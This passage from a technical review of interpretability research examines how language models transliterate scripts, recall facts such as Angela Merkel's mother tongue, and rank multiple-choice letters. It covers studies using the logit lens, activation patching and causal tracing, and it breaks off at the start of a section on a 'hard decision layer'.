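Gurgurov and colleagues first used the logit lens on transliteration, in which a model rewrites a word in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va") appeared in its middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters did. They then measured how often this happens in the last ten layers of several models, and found Latin-letter forms at noticeable rates for all five target scripts tested. Ten layers are nearly a third of Llama-3.1-8B but only an eighth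 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. They treat these readings as a sign of what the lens can decode, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

Their patching experiments provide causal evidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of prompts with the same content in two scripts and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other. In Hindi, five heads in layers 20 to 30 (numbered 0 to 31) had the largest effect on whether the next token was in Devanagari. Two of the five were in layer 30, the second-to-last.

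The researchers then patched all five heads while the model generated longer answers to 70 new prompts. The prompts were in Latin letters, and the patched outputs came from runs on the Devanagari versions. Patching the heads only for the first token switched 36 percent of the answers to Devanagari, while patching them for every token switched all of them. Patching five randomly chosen heads never caused a switch, and neither did patching only the top two or three. The same heads also switched the script in most of the other languages tested. For example, when the researchers patched the ten leading heads from the Arabic experiments, a Russian answer changed from Cyrillic to Latin letters and remained coherent.

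In this case, late layers causally affect how the model writes its answer, including layers in the last tenth of the stack. The experiment gives no reason to think that they choose the concept, because the paired prompts had the same content and so patching could not have detected such a choice. These heads pass on information about the prompt's script, which was available from the first layer, rather than deciding the script on their own.

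The model can also do without the ten leading heads in most cases. When Gurgurov and colleagues set these heads' output to zero, 20 percent of the answers that should have been in Devanagari switched to Latin letters. The rest stayed in Devanagari, so other parts of the model must be able to supply the same information.

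## Recalling a fact: what patching finds in the early and middle layers

To continue "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a language model has to retrieve a fact that isn't in the prompt. The two most important positions are the last token of the name, which is the first point where the model has read the full name, and "is", the last token of the prompt. Most of the experiments below change the model's state at the name to find out how many layers have to process the name before the model can answer.

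### Assembling a name from its tokens

A tokenizer may split a name into pieces that mean little on their own, so the model has to combine them before it can retrieve anything about the subject. The combined meaning can only form at the last piece, the first position with access to all the others. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. A model can't add information about Seattle at "Space" because it has not yet processed "Needle".

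Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". At layer 30, the second-to-last, they compared the state at the last piece with the model's state for the intact word. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. "Po" and "or" scored 0.91, so the model recovered the word well, but "err" and "or" scored only 0.48. Poor recovery also affects the output. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word and predicted "raft".

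Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones. "Po-or" and "err-or" share their last piece, so any difference at that position must come from the earlier piece. They copied layer 1's attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. On average, patching such pairs this way closed 53 percent of the gap in similarity to the successful word, more than patching any other single component at any layer. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the same patch closed only 1 percent of the gap, while patching layer 1's feed-forward output closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one.

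Early attention also moves information between separate words, so phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" served as a comparison. Patching layer 1's attention closed 6.2 percent of the gap for these phrases, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure.

Words split into more pieces need more layers. For two-piece words, the state at the last piece contained most of what the model needed by layer 2. For six-piece words, it did so by layer 6. The middle pieces pass on information from the first. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, took one to five layers for two-piece words. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten.

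*From Tokens to Words* (2024) had already described a similar process, in which attention gathers the pieces and the feed-forward parts then retrieve the whole word. Busigin and Pinter doubt that the second stage is a discrete lookup. When they scaled the output of layer 1's feed-forward part from zero to its normal size, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump that a lookup should produce.

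Their method can't test "Angela Merkel", because it needs a single-token version of the word for comparison. The evidence on names is less direct. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that early layers direct more of their attention to nearby tokens than later layers do, as one would expect if they join first names to last names. *Patchscopes* (2024) presents a method for inserting a state into a different prompt so that the model describes what the state represents. Given the layer 6 state for "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model described the right person. But the last token does not always hold the entire name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), the model Phi-2 could regenerate a name from the state at its last token in 64 percent of cases without context and 93 percent with context.

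### Causal tracing

Much of the research on factual recall builds on causal tracing, a form of denoising that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced to find the states that matter most for a fact. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject, here "Angela Merkel", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. They then restore a single state $h$ from a run on the intact prompt. The indirect effect of that state is the amount by which it raises the probability of the correct answer $o$:

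$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{corrupted, with } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. This effect at the subject was the new discovery. Restoring late-layer states at the last position of the prompt also had a strong effect, which they call unsurprising.

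They traced it mainly to the feed-forward parts. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. In a further test, they restored a state but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers largely kept it. The early states evidently depend on the middle layers' feed-forward parts to make them useful for the answer.

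From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. To test the idea, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of one feed-forward part so that the model associates a subject with a new fact, such as the Space Needle with Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

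Later research supports their finding about the position. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in all the language models it covers, one in early layers at the subject and one in middle to late layers at the last token. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing on rules and formulas in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and also found the strongest effects at the last subject token.

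The layer is much less consistent. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in GPT-2 XL almost disappeared when they swapped words instead of adding noise. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. The type of component varies too. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Qwen-based models rely more on attention than on feed-forward parts for factual recall. Causal tracing is therefore better evidence about which token matters than about which layer does.

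### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

Causal tracing shows which states contain useful information, but not when that information moves to the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues measured the timing with attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of adjacent layers, and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each.

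Blocking the subject's tokens reduced the probability by up to 60 percent, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, such as "mother tongue of", reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first and information about the subject later. Fierro and colleagues found a similar order by patching multilingual models.

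Geva and colleagues describe factual recall as a three-step process. The first step is entity enrichment, in which early layers add many associations to the state at the subject's last token. When they read this state with the logit lens in GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured enrichment over many subjects as the share of the top fifty tokens, excluding common words, that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward parts reduced it by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

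The second step is relation propagation, in which information about what the prompt asks for, in this case a language, reaches the last position. The third is attribute extraction, in which attention at the last position uses the relation to obtain the requested attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2 percent of the prompts, the attention output of at least one layer, decoded on its own, gave the model's final answer as the top token (compared with 31.3 percent for feed-forward outputs). These extractions occurred in the same upper layers where blocking the subject did the most damage.

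Attention helps select the answer in this step rather than just copying a finished one. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the logit lens reading of the subject's state, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. On this account, the state at "Merkel" holds many associations with her, and attention selects "German" because the state at the last position indicates that the answer should be a language. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that lens readings like this rank are only approximate.

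Geva and colleagues also found signs that attention heads store facts themselves. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some head linked the subject directly to the answer. These heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45, in the second half of the model. Extraction still depended on how earlier layers had processed the subject's tokens, and it fell by up to half when the attention sublayers were given a representation of those tokens from an earlier layer.

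*Summing Up the Facts* finds a less orderly process, in which four independent mechanisms each add to the score of the correct answer, and any one may contribute too little to produce the answer alone. The last position may therefore build up "German" from several sources rather than receive it in a single step.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers in turn. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that existing editing methods normally change.

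The tracing results barely helped predict which edits would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

One reason is that ROME's success varied little between layers, with an average score above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. The last layer is an expected exception, because no attention step remains after it to carry a change at the subject to the final position. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2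 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, the same kind of input that causal tracing uses.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what the others contribute. They still consider causal tracing informative about where a representation contains a fact during a run, though not about where editing the weights works best. For example, causal tracing correctly pointed to the last subject token, where ROME is most effective on average.

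*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up research that confirms the mismatch in further models, but it does not appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers with low tracing scores.

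### Finding the layers that a fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a minimal set of layers that have to process the name, rather than for the layer with the strongest effect. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they used 2,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

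Their first operation, called lock, finds where the necessary processing of the name ends. They take the state at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and write it into all later layers at the same position. This freezes the name's state while the rest of the prompt, including the last position, goes through the remaining layers as usual. They start at the lowest layer and move up until the model outputs "German" despite the freeze. In their illustrative example, this happens at layer 9.

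The model may not need every layer up to that point. The researchers test this with an operation called isolate, which selects certain layers as a path, and a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The first layer on the path receives the original token vectors of "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. The layers in between receive the states for Bill Gates, so any information that the rest of the prompt takes from them is about the wrong person. If the model still outputs "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

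Hochman and colleagues build the path with a greedy search, which skips as many layers as possible at each step. In the Merkel example, sending the token vectors straight to layer 5 makes the model output "English", so that jump is too long. Sending them to layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until locking the output of the newest path layer preserves the answer. Removing any layer from the resulting path breaks it, but a shorter path through other layers may exist.

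Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the locked layer, to look for alternative paths that end deeper in the model. The table gives the results for both searches. Layers are numbered from 0, and path lengths count the token vectors as one step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the primary path, average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the primary path, average | 5.9 | 8.0 |
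| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Last layer of the alternative path, average | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the alternative path, average | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The primary paths end about 18 percent of the way through Llama and 25 percent of the way through Qwen, although some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20. Most paths contain several layers, so no single layer retrieves the fact. The evidence that paths skip layers is much stronger for Qwen. Llama's primary paths skip only 0.7 layers on average, and two-thirds of them skip none.

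The states for Bill Gates might have distorted the search by introducing conflicting information, so Hochman and colleagues repeated it and gave the skipped layers the latest Merkel state instead. The primary paths hardly changed. Their average length in Llama was 5.88, compared with 5.91 before.

They also used Patchscopes to test whether the model could reconstruct the full name from a state on the path. It could on only 13 percent of Llama's primary paths and 9 percent of Qwen's. A model apparently doesn't need to form a state that decodes as "Angela Merkel" before it can recall her mother tongue, although the test may miss names that the state represents in another form.

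### Why a ready name is not yet an answer

The lock operation freezes only the name's state. The last position still goes through all 32 layers and can attend to the frozen state at any of them, so we can't conclude that Llama settles on "German" at layer 4 or 5.

Hochman and colleagues tested whether the last position had already received the answer by the time the name needed no further processing. They ran the primary path to its end and then replaced the name's state in all later layers with the one for Bill Gates. If the last position had already received the answer, the replacement would not have affected the output. Llama failed to give the correct answer in 99.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 99.4 percent, so the last position still depended on the name's state in those later layers.

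This test doesn't show when the transfer happens, because it replaces the state in all later layers at once. Geva and colleagues used knockout experiments to locate it in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Dumas and colleagues found a similar result in translation experiments with Llama 2 7B, where they could still change the concept at the input word up to layer 15. The claim that facts appear only at the last layer is based on logit lens readings at the last position, so it is compatible with processing at the name finishing early.

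The frozen state also doesn't have to contain "German". It may represent Merkel in enough detail for later attention heads to produce the answer, and Geva and colleagues found heads that could do this. The lock would succeed in either case. Word order may also matter, because "mother tongue" comes before the name in this prompt, so the layers at "Merkel" can already use the question to favour her language. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found no strong trend, but their sample was small.

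In many cases, the finished state of the name is not enough either. When Hochman and colleagues inserted the finished Merkel state only into the layers above the path and used the Gates states below, Llama failed to give the correct answer in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56 percent. Information about Gates spreading from the lower layers could explain some of these failures. But when the finished Merkel state was inserted into every layer, which removes Gates entirely, Llama still failed in 37 percent of cases and Qwen in 63 percent. Early layers don't normally receive such a state, which could itself cause some failures.

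Testing each layer on the path gives more direct evidence. In half of Llama's primary paths and 64 percent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to both transform the name's own state and pass information from the name to later positions. About 15 percent of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, which Hochman and colleagues did not expect. So the last position can depend on information that leaves the name both before and after the name's state is ready.

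### Several routes to the same fact

The alternative paths make it harder to assign a fact to one location. They end around the middle of the stack and mostly use deeper layers than the primary paths. Hochman and colleagues also combined the beginning of a primary path with the end of an alternative one, and at least one such combination worked for 35 percent of the prompts in Llama and 33 percent in Qwen.

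This is what the distributed-computation account predicts. If removing layer 4 breaks one path to "German", the model may still have another, and other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Likewise, a peak in causal tracing identifies a layer where restoring a state works well, but restoring a state at other layers may also work.

This may also explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes any stage needed to process a name, even if the knowledge is elsewhere. They did not test this by editing the models.

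It is also uncertain whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation, because Hochman and colleagues observed them only by intervening. They think the paths could be remnants of training. There may also be more paths than they found, since a greedy search misses many combinations of layers.

The method also affects the depth of the alternative paths. When the skipped layers received Merkel's state instead of Gates's, the average end of these paths moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen. In Llama, layers 27 to 30 each appeared in 9 to 15 percent of the paths, up from 1 to 3 percent. Some of the final layers can therefore help process a name when an experiment leaves that work to them, but the primary paths end much earlier, which suggests that the model rarely needs those layers to process a name.

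Later layers don't always seem to make up for missing early processing. LLaVA models add image input to an existing language model. *Too Late to Recall* reports that when these models try to recall a fact about something in a picture, only the site at the last position is active, whereas the underlying language models also use early feed-forward layers at the name. It suggests that losing this early step is a main reason factual recall breaks down in LLaVA models.

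## Recalling a fact: answers the logit lens sees only at the end

In patching experiments, models often finish processing a name in the early layers and use it in the middle ones. The logit lens makes recall seem to happen later. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) reports that in several models, most correct answers to factual questions are missing from the lens's top predictions at every layer before the last. Gao calls this late crystallization.

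If answers form in the last layer, that supports the late-resolution account. But Gao also describes the knowledge as implicitly present in the residual stream before it becomes visible, as expected under the late-readout account. We therefore need to know both whether the answers appear at the end and whether the model chooses them there.

### The emergence point

Gao used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of them about popular misconceptions. For each question, Gao took the first token $a$ of the correct answer and recorded its rank in the logit lens reading at every layer. The emergence point is the first layer at which the token reaches the top ten:

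$$L_{\text{emergence}} = \min\{\, l : \mathrm{rank}(a,\; W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)) \le 10 \,\}$$

If the token is not in the top ten at any intermediate layer, Gao sets the emergence point to the last layer. The table gives the results for TruthfulQA and for a control task in which the models classified the sentiment of a text.

| Model | Layers | Average emergence point | Answers not in the top ten before the last layer | The same share for sentiment |
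|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% | 100% |

Gao concludes from the low sentiment figures for Qwen and Mistral that late crystallization is specific to facts. A tuned lens gave almost the same share for Qwen2.5-7B as the logit lens, 85.7 percent, which Gao takes as evidence that the result is not an artifact of the logit lens. Even when the top ten was widened to the top hundred, 64.7 percent of the answers did not appear there until the last layer.

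The average emergence point also varied with the type of question. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was layer 22.1 of 28 for the category Logical Falsehood, which Gao regards as computable. For history, psychology and weather, which Gao regards as memorized, it was 28.0 without exception.

### Late or never

In Qwen2.5-7B, a token has an emergence point of 28 if it enters the top ten only at the output or never enters it. Gao combines these two cases in a row labelled "final / never", which contains 702 of the 817 answers. *MechLens* does not report how many of those 702 tokens are in the top ten at the output.

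This affects the averages too. If two out of ten answers enter the top ten at layer 20 and the other eight never do, the average emergence point is layer 26.4 of 28, or 94 percent depth, although nothing emerged after layer 20. Without the answers assigned to the last layer, Gao's averages work out to roughly 70 to 80 percent depth in five of the six models and less than 50 percent in Pythia. These figures also leave out any answer that truly appeared at the last layer, so they are biased towards early layers, but they show how much the reported averages depend on the default value.

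If most of the 702 tokens are in the top ten at the output, they become readable abruptly in the last layer, but the model may have settled on them earlier. If most are not in the top ten, the model was about to begin its answer with some other word. The 85.9 percent would then mainly be cases in which the model did not give the reference answer, and would be weak evidence of when it settles on the answers it does give.

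Several signs suggest that the second possibility explains much of the result. On the benchmark's multiple-choice measure, Qwen2.5-7B gave the true option a higher probability than every false one on only 22 percent of the questions. This is only a hint, because the score covers whole answers and the emergence point covers only their first token. Mistral scored slightly lower, at 20 percent, yet most of its tokens reached the top ten early.

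Pythia and Gemma had a late share of 100 percent on the sentiment control, and Gao excludes them from the comparison because they can't classify sentiment without examples in the prompt. So the measure reaches its maximum when a model can't do the task, and the same inability could be raising the late share on the factual questions. An instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had a late share of 37.3 percent on the factual questions, less than half that of the original model. Gao suggests that this training changes where knowledge becomes visible. It may also simply make the model more likely to begin its reply the way the reference answer does.

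*Darkness Visible* (2026) separates the two outcomes for a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens of text. Using a tuned lens, it finds that the correct next token first ranked top at the last layer in 3 percent of cases and never ranked top in 53 percent. Gao's definition would count both groups as late, for a total of 56 percent, nearly all of them tokens the model never predicted. Ordinary text is harder to predict than the answer to a well-known question, so the proportions for facts may well differ.

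### Why the tuned lens does not settle it

The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, so it should show a different word whenever the model is about to produce one. We would therefore expect the two lenses to agree if the model was never going to output the reference token.

The logit lens and the tuned lens also agree less often than you would expect from their totals. Gao reports that they gave the same emergence point for 74.9 percent of the questions. Since each lens placed about 86 percent of the answers at the last layer, at least 11 percent emerged there according to the logit lens but not the tuned lens, and about as many according to the tuned lens but not the logit lens.

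The average layer also differs, at 27.3 for the logit lens and 25.1 for the tuned lens. For the roughly 14 percent of answers that each lens found before the last layer, this implies an average of about layer 23 with the logit lens and layer 8 with the tuned lens. Layer 8 seems very early for recalling a fact. Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to predict frequent words in early layers, so it may just have been predicting common sentence openings.

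### What the first token represents

The wording of TruthfulQA's answers makes that explanation plausible. The dataset's page, *truthful qa*, lists "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" as the best answer to what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Its first token is presumably "The", which has nothing to do with digestion. Other accepted answers begin with "Nothing" or "You", but some false answers also begin with "You", such as "You grow watermelons in your stomach".

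In Gao's Eiffel Tower example, early predictions such as "The" and "It" don't yet contain the answer, and "Paris" appears at the end. For the watermelon question, however, "The" would count as the answer. The emergence point can therefore be early even if the model hasn't recalled anything, or late because the model ranks a different opening higher.

The contrast between computable and memorized answers has a similar weakness. The Logical Falsehood category includes questions such as "Are all dogs dogs?", with reference answers that begin with "Yes" or "No". A model can place both words in its top ten once it has identified a yes-or-no question, before it has determined which is right. This could explain layer 22.1 even if computing and remembering don't differ.

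The same applies to the sentiment task, which has only two possible answers. With four examples in the prompt, Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B ranked both sentiment labels near the top by its middle layers, but on average ranked "positive" first until the last layer. The correct label would therefore meet a top-ten threshold early, even where the model had not yet chosen between the two. Facts with many possible answers don't have this advantage, so the control does not show that the model decides on facts later than on other answers.

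Gao also tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and found a late share of 98.2 percent. *MechLens* does not specify whether the tracked token was the letter of the correct option or the first word of its text. If it was the word, the model had little reason to begin its reply with it, especially if the prompt left out the options. If it was the letter, the result is surprising, because Gupta and colleagues found that the valid letters were among the top-ranked tokens by the middle layers of other models. The late share was highest for science and mathematics questions, at 99.1 percent, compared with 98.0 percent for the humanities, although one would expect more of the science and mathematics answers to be computable.

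### Removing the normalization and the attention heads

To find out what causes the late appearance, Gao removed the final normalization from Qwen2.5-7B's readings. The late share stayed at exactly 85.9 percent, and Gao concludes that late crystallization is a property of the residual stream itself. But normalization mainly rescales a vector, and multiplying a vector by a positive constant $c$ cannot change the order of the logits:

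$$W_U(c\,v) = c\,W_U v$$

Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so every token keeps its rank. Normalization layers usually also weight each coordinate separately, which can change the ranks, but *MechLens* does not say whether the ablation removed these weights. If it removed only the rescaling, the result had to be identical.

The same equation implies that multiplying the normalized vector by 1.2 or 1.5 should not change the late share. Gao reports that the share rose to 87.6 and 95.7 percent, while factors of 0.5 and 0.8 left it unchanged. The definition of the emergence point can't produce this pattern, so the scaling must have changed something else in the procedure. Without an explanation, the experiment is weak evidence for any account.

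Gao then removed attention heads one at a time at the layer of the emergence point and measured how far the correct token fell in rank. The effects were spread almost evenly over the heads in all five models tested. Gao infers that no head is critical and that the whole residual stream produces the answer. But for most of the questions in four of these models, the layer of the emergence point is the last one by default. No head in the last layer would stand out if earlier heads had already supplied the answer, or if the model never reached it. Gao also doesn't report the size of the effects, so they could all have been negligible.

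Gao also argues that the late share predicts which method best improves a model's truthfulness. Steering raised the multiple-choice scores of Llama and Mistral by about a third. A method that contrasts the predictions of early and late layers did better in Qwen, which has a higher late share, but its lead there was not statistically significant. Gao describes the relationship as steady, but steering's lead was larger in Llama than in Mistral, even though Llama has the higher late share. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and the late share could affect how well an intervention works without showing where the model settles on an answer.

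### Restricting the test to answers the model gives

Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem of missing answers by tracking only facts that the model recalled correctly. With the tuned lens, single-token answers first ranked top at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. When an answer had several tokens, its first token didn't rank top until about layer 25. The pattern was similar for the layer from which the token stayed top, so brief early appearances don't explain the overall result.

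Gao found that 93.4 percent of answers in the same Pythia model never reached the top ten before the last layer. The two experiments also differ in their questions, prompts and lenses, so correctness may not explain the whole gap. But Gupta and colleagues' result shows that this model's correct factual answers don't generally stay unreadable until the end.

Another comparison suggests that correctness does affect the timing. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reports that when a model recalls a fact correctly, the logit lens shows the answer well before the end and keeps showing it. When the model gets a known fact wrong, the lens shows the wrong answer only in the last two layers. A benchmark on which models mostly prefer falsehoods will therefore make factual recall seem to happen later than it does when the model answers correctly.

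A model can retrieve information about the correct answer and still answer wrongly. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) found that for some questions that models got wrong, the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers had retrieved a significant amount of this information, but attention failed to extract it. Gao's 702 answers could include such cases.

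### Available to the model but not to the lens

Even for correct answers, a lens can show the word later than the model could use it, as the toy model with six layers demonstrated. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, measured how large this mismatch is in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The logit lens checks how far a state points along a word's row in the unembedding, $u_w$. The later layers may respond to a different direction. If $J_l$ is the matrix that describes how a small change $\delta$ at layer $l$ affects the final state on average, then, leaving normalization aside,

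$$\text{change seen by the logit lens} = u_w^\top \delta, \qquad \text{change in the final logit} \approx u_w^\top J_l\, \delta$$

The final logit increases most when $\delta$ points along $J_l^\top u_w$, the direction the Jacobian lens uses. Across 203 words, the cosine similarity between this direction and $u_w$ averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. At layer 8, a change well suited to making the model produce a word therefore barely shows up in the logit lens.

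The Jacobian lens also misses some information that the model can use. In prompts that ask for an antonym or a French translation, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the whole state of one input word with that of another. The model then gave the answer for the new word in 80 percent of the antonym prompts and 88 percent of the translation prompts. Yet at layer 4, the lens ranked the input word only about 200th at its own position, so the state evidently contained the word in a form that the lens could not read.

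For facts, the delay between the two seems shorter. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched the last position in prompts such as "The capital of France is" with the state from the same prompt about Japan. Agarwal tested every other layer to find where "Tokyo" became the output in more than 40 percent of cases.

| Model | Layers | Patch at the last position works from | Relative depth |
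|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 20 | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 18 | 64% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 24 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 32 | 89% |

In Llama-3-8B, this is the same depth at which Gupta and colleagues could read single-token answers with the tuned lens. So the lens and patching results for that model largely agree once the lens readings cover only correct answers, though the prompts were different. In Qwen2.5-3B, the depth is much later, close to the final layers, so Gao may be right that Qwen models settle facts unusually late. Agarwal also patched the position of the country name. In the early and middle layers, this changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases, while patches at the last position still had almost no effect.

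### An experiment that could decide the matter

To tell whether a model settles on an answer late or a lens only detects it late, researchers need to use patching and a lens on the same prompts, and only on prompts where the model gives that answer. Zahedi and colleagues did this with questions like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", keeping the 25 questions about US states that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly.

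In the Dallas example, patching the last position with the state from a question about Oakland had no effect up to layer 24, but from layer 25 it changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across the 25 questions, the capital typically appeared among the Jacobian lens's top five words from layer 27, and among the logit lens's slightly later. The state at the last position was enough to determine the answer about two layers before the answer was readable, and both happened before the last tenth of the layers. In the Dallas example, "Austin" did not become the top word until layer 31, so counting only the top word makes the delay look longer.

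A whole-state patch at layer 25 might carry only "Texas" and leave the later layers to find its capital, since the lens showed "Texas" at the last position at that depth. To test this, Zahedi and colleagues replaced only the part of the state that the lens decoded as "Texas" with the corresponding part for "California". If the later layers were using that part to look up the capital, the answer should have become "Sacramento", but the model answered "California". Across the US questions, such swaps produced the new state's capital in at most 8 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for the same swap at the position of "Dallas" at layer 21.

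They conclude that the model works out the capital from the information at the city's name, not from the readable copy at the end. If so, the patched hidden state at layer 25 probably already contained something specific to Austin, although the lens showed "Texas". This favours late readout, but the evidence is limited to one small model, and the swap may have failed because the lens's direction for "Texas" doesn't match what the later layers use at that position.

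A more direct test would use prompts that lead to "Austin" by two routes, one through Texas and one through a landmark in the city, and look for the signal that the late-readout account predicts they share. Researchers could then patch only that signal into the middle layers while the model answers another question. If the model says "Austin", it has settled on the city by that point, whatever the lens shows.

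## Answering a multiple-choice question: the layer where the ranking settles

Questions that a model answers in its own words are hard to study with a lens, because a correct reply may begin with an unexpected word. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the expected answer is a letter, so researchers can compare the scores of A, B, C and D at every layer.

The multiple-choice format adds a step, however. If the question is what colour corn is, the model has to identify yellow as the answer and then find the letter assigned to "yellow" in the prompt. Researchers call this second step symbol binding, and some models can identify an answer but can't bind it to a letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, scoring them both on the letter and on the text of the options.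 The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26 percent on letters, about chance, and 32 percent on text. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 percent on letters and 65 percent on text. It was also the only one to beat chance on a made-up test that required no knowledge, only picking the option named in the prompt.

If the letters' scores change abruptly at some layer, the model may be choosing an option there, or it may be looking up the letter for an option it has already chosen.

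### A sudden change in the ranking

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for such a change in four instruction-trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the four option letters, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. They then took the letter that ranked first at the output and traced its average rank back through the layers.

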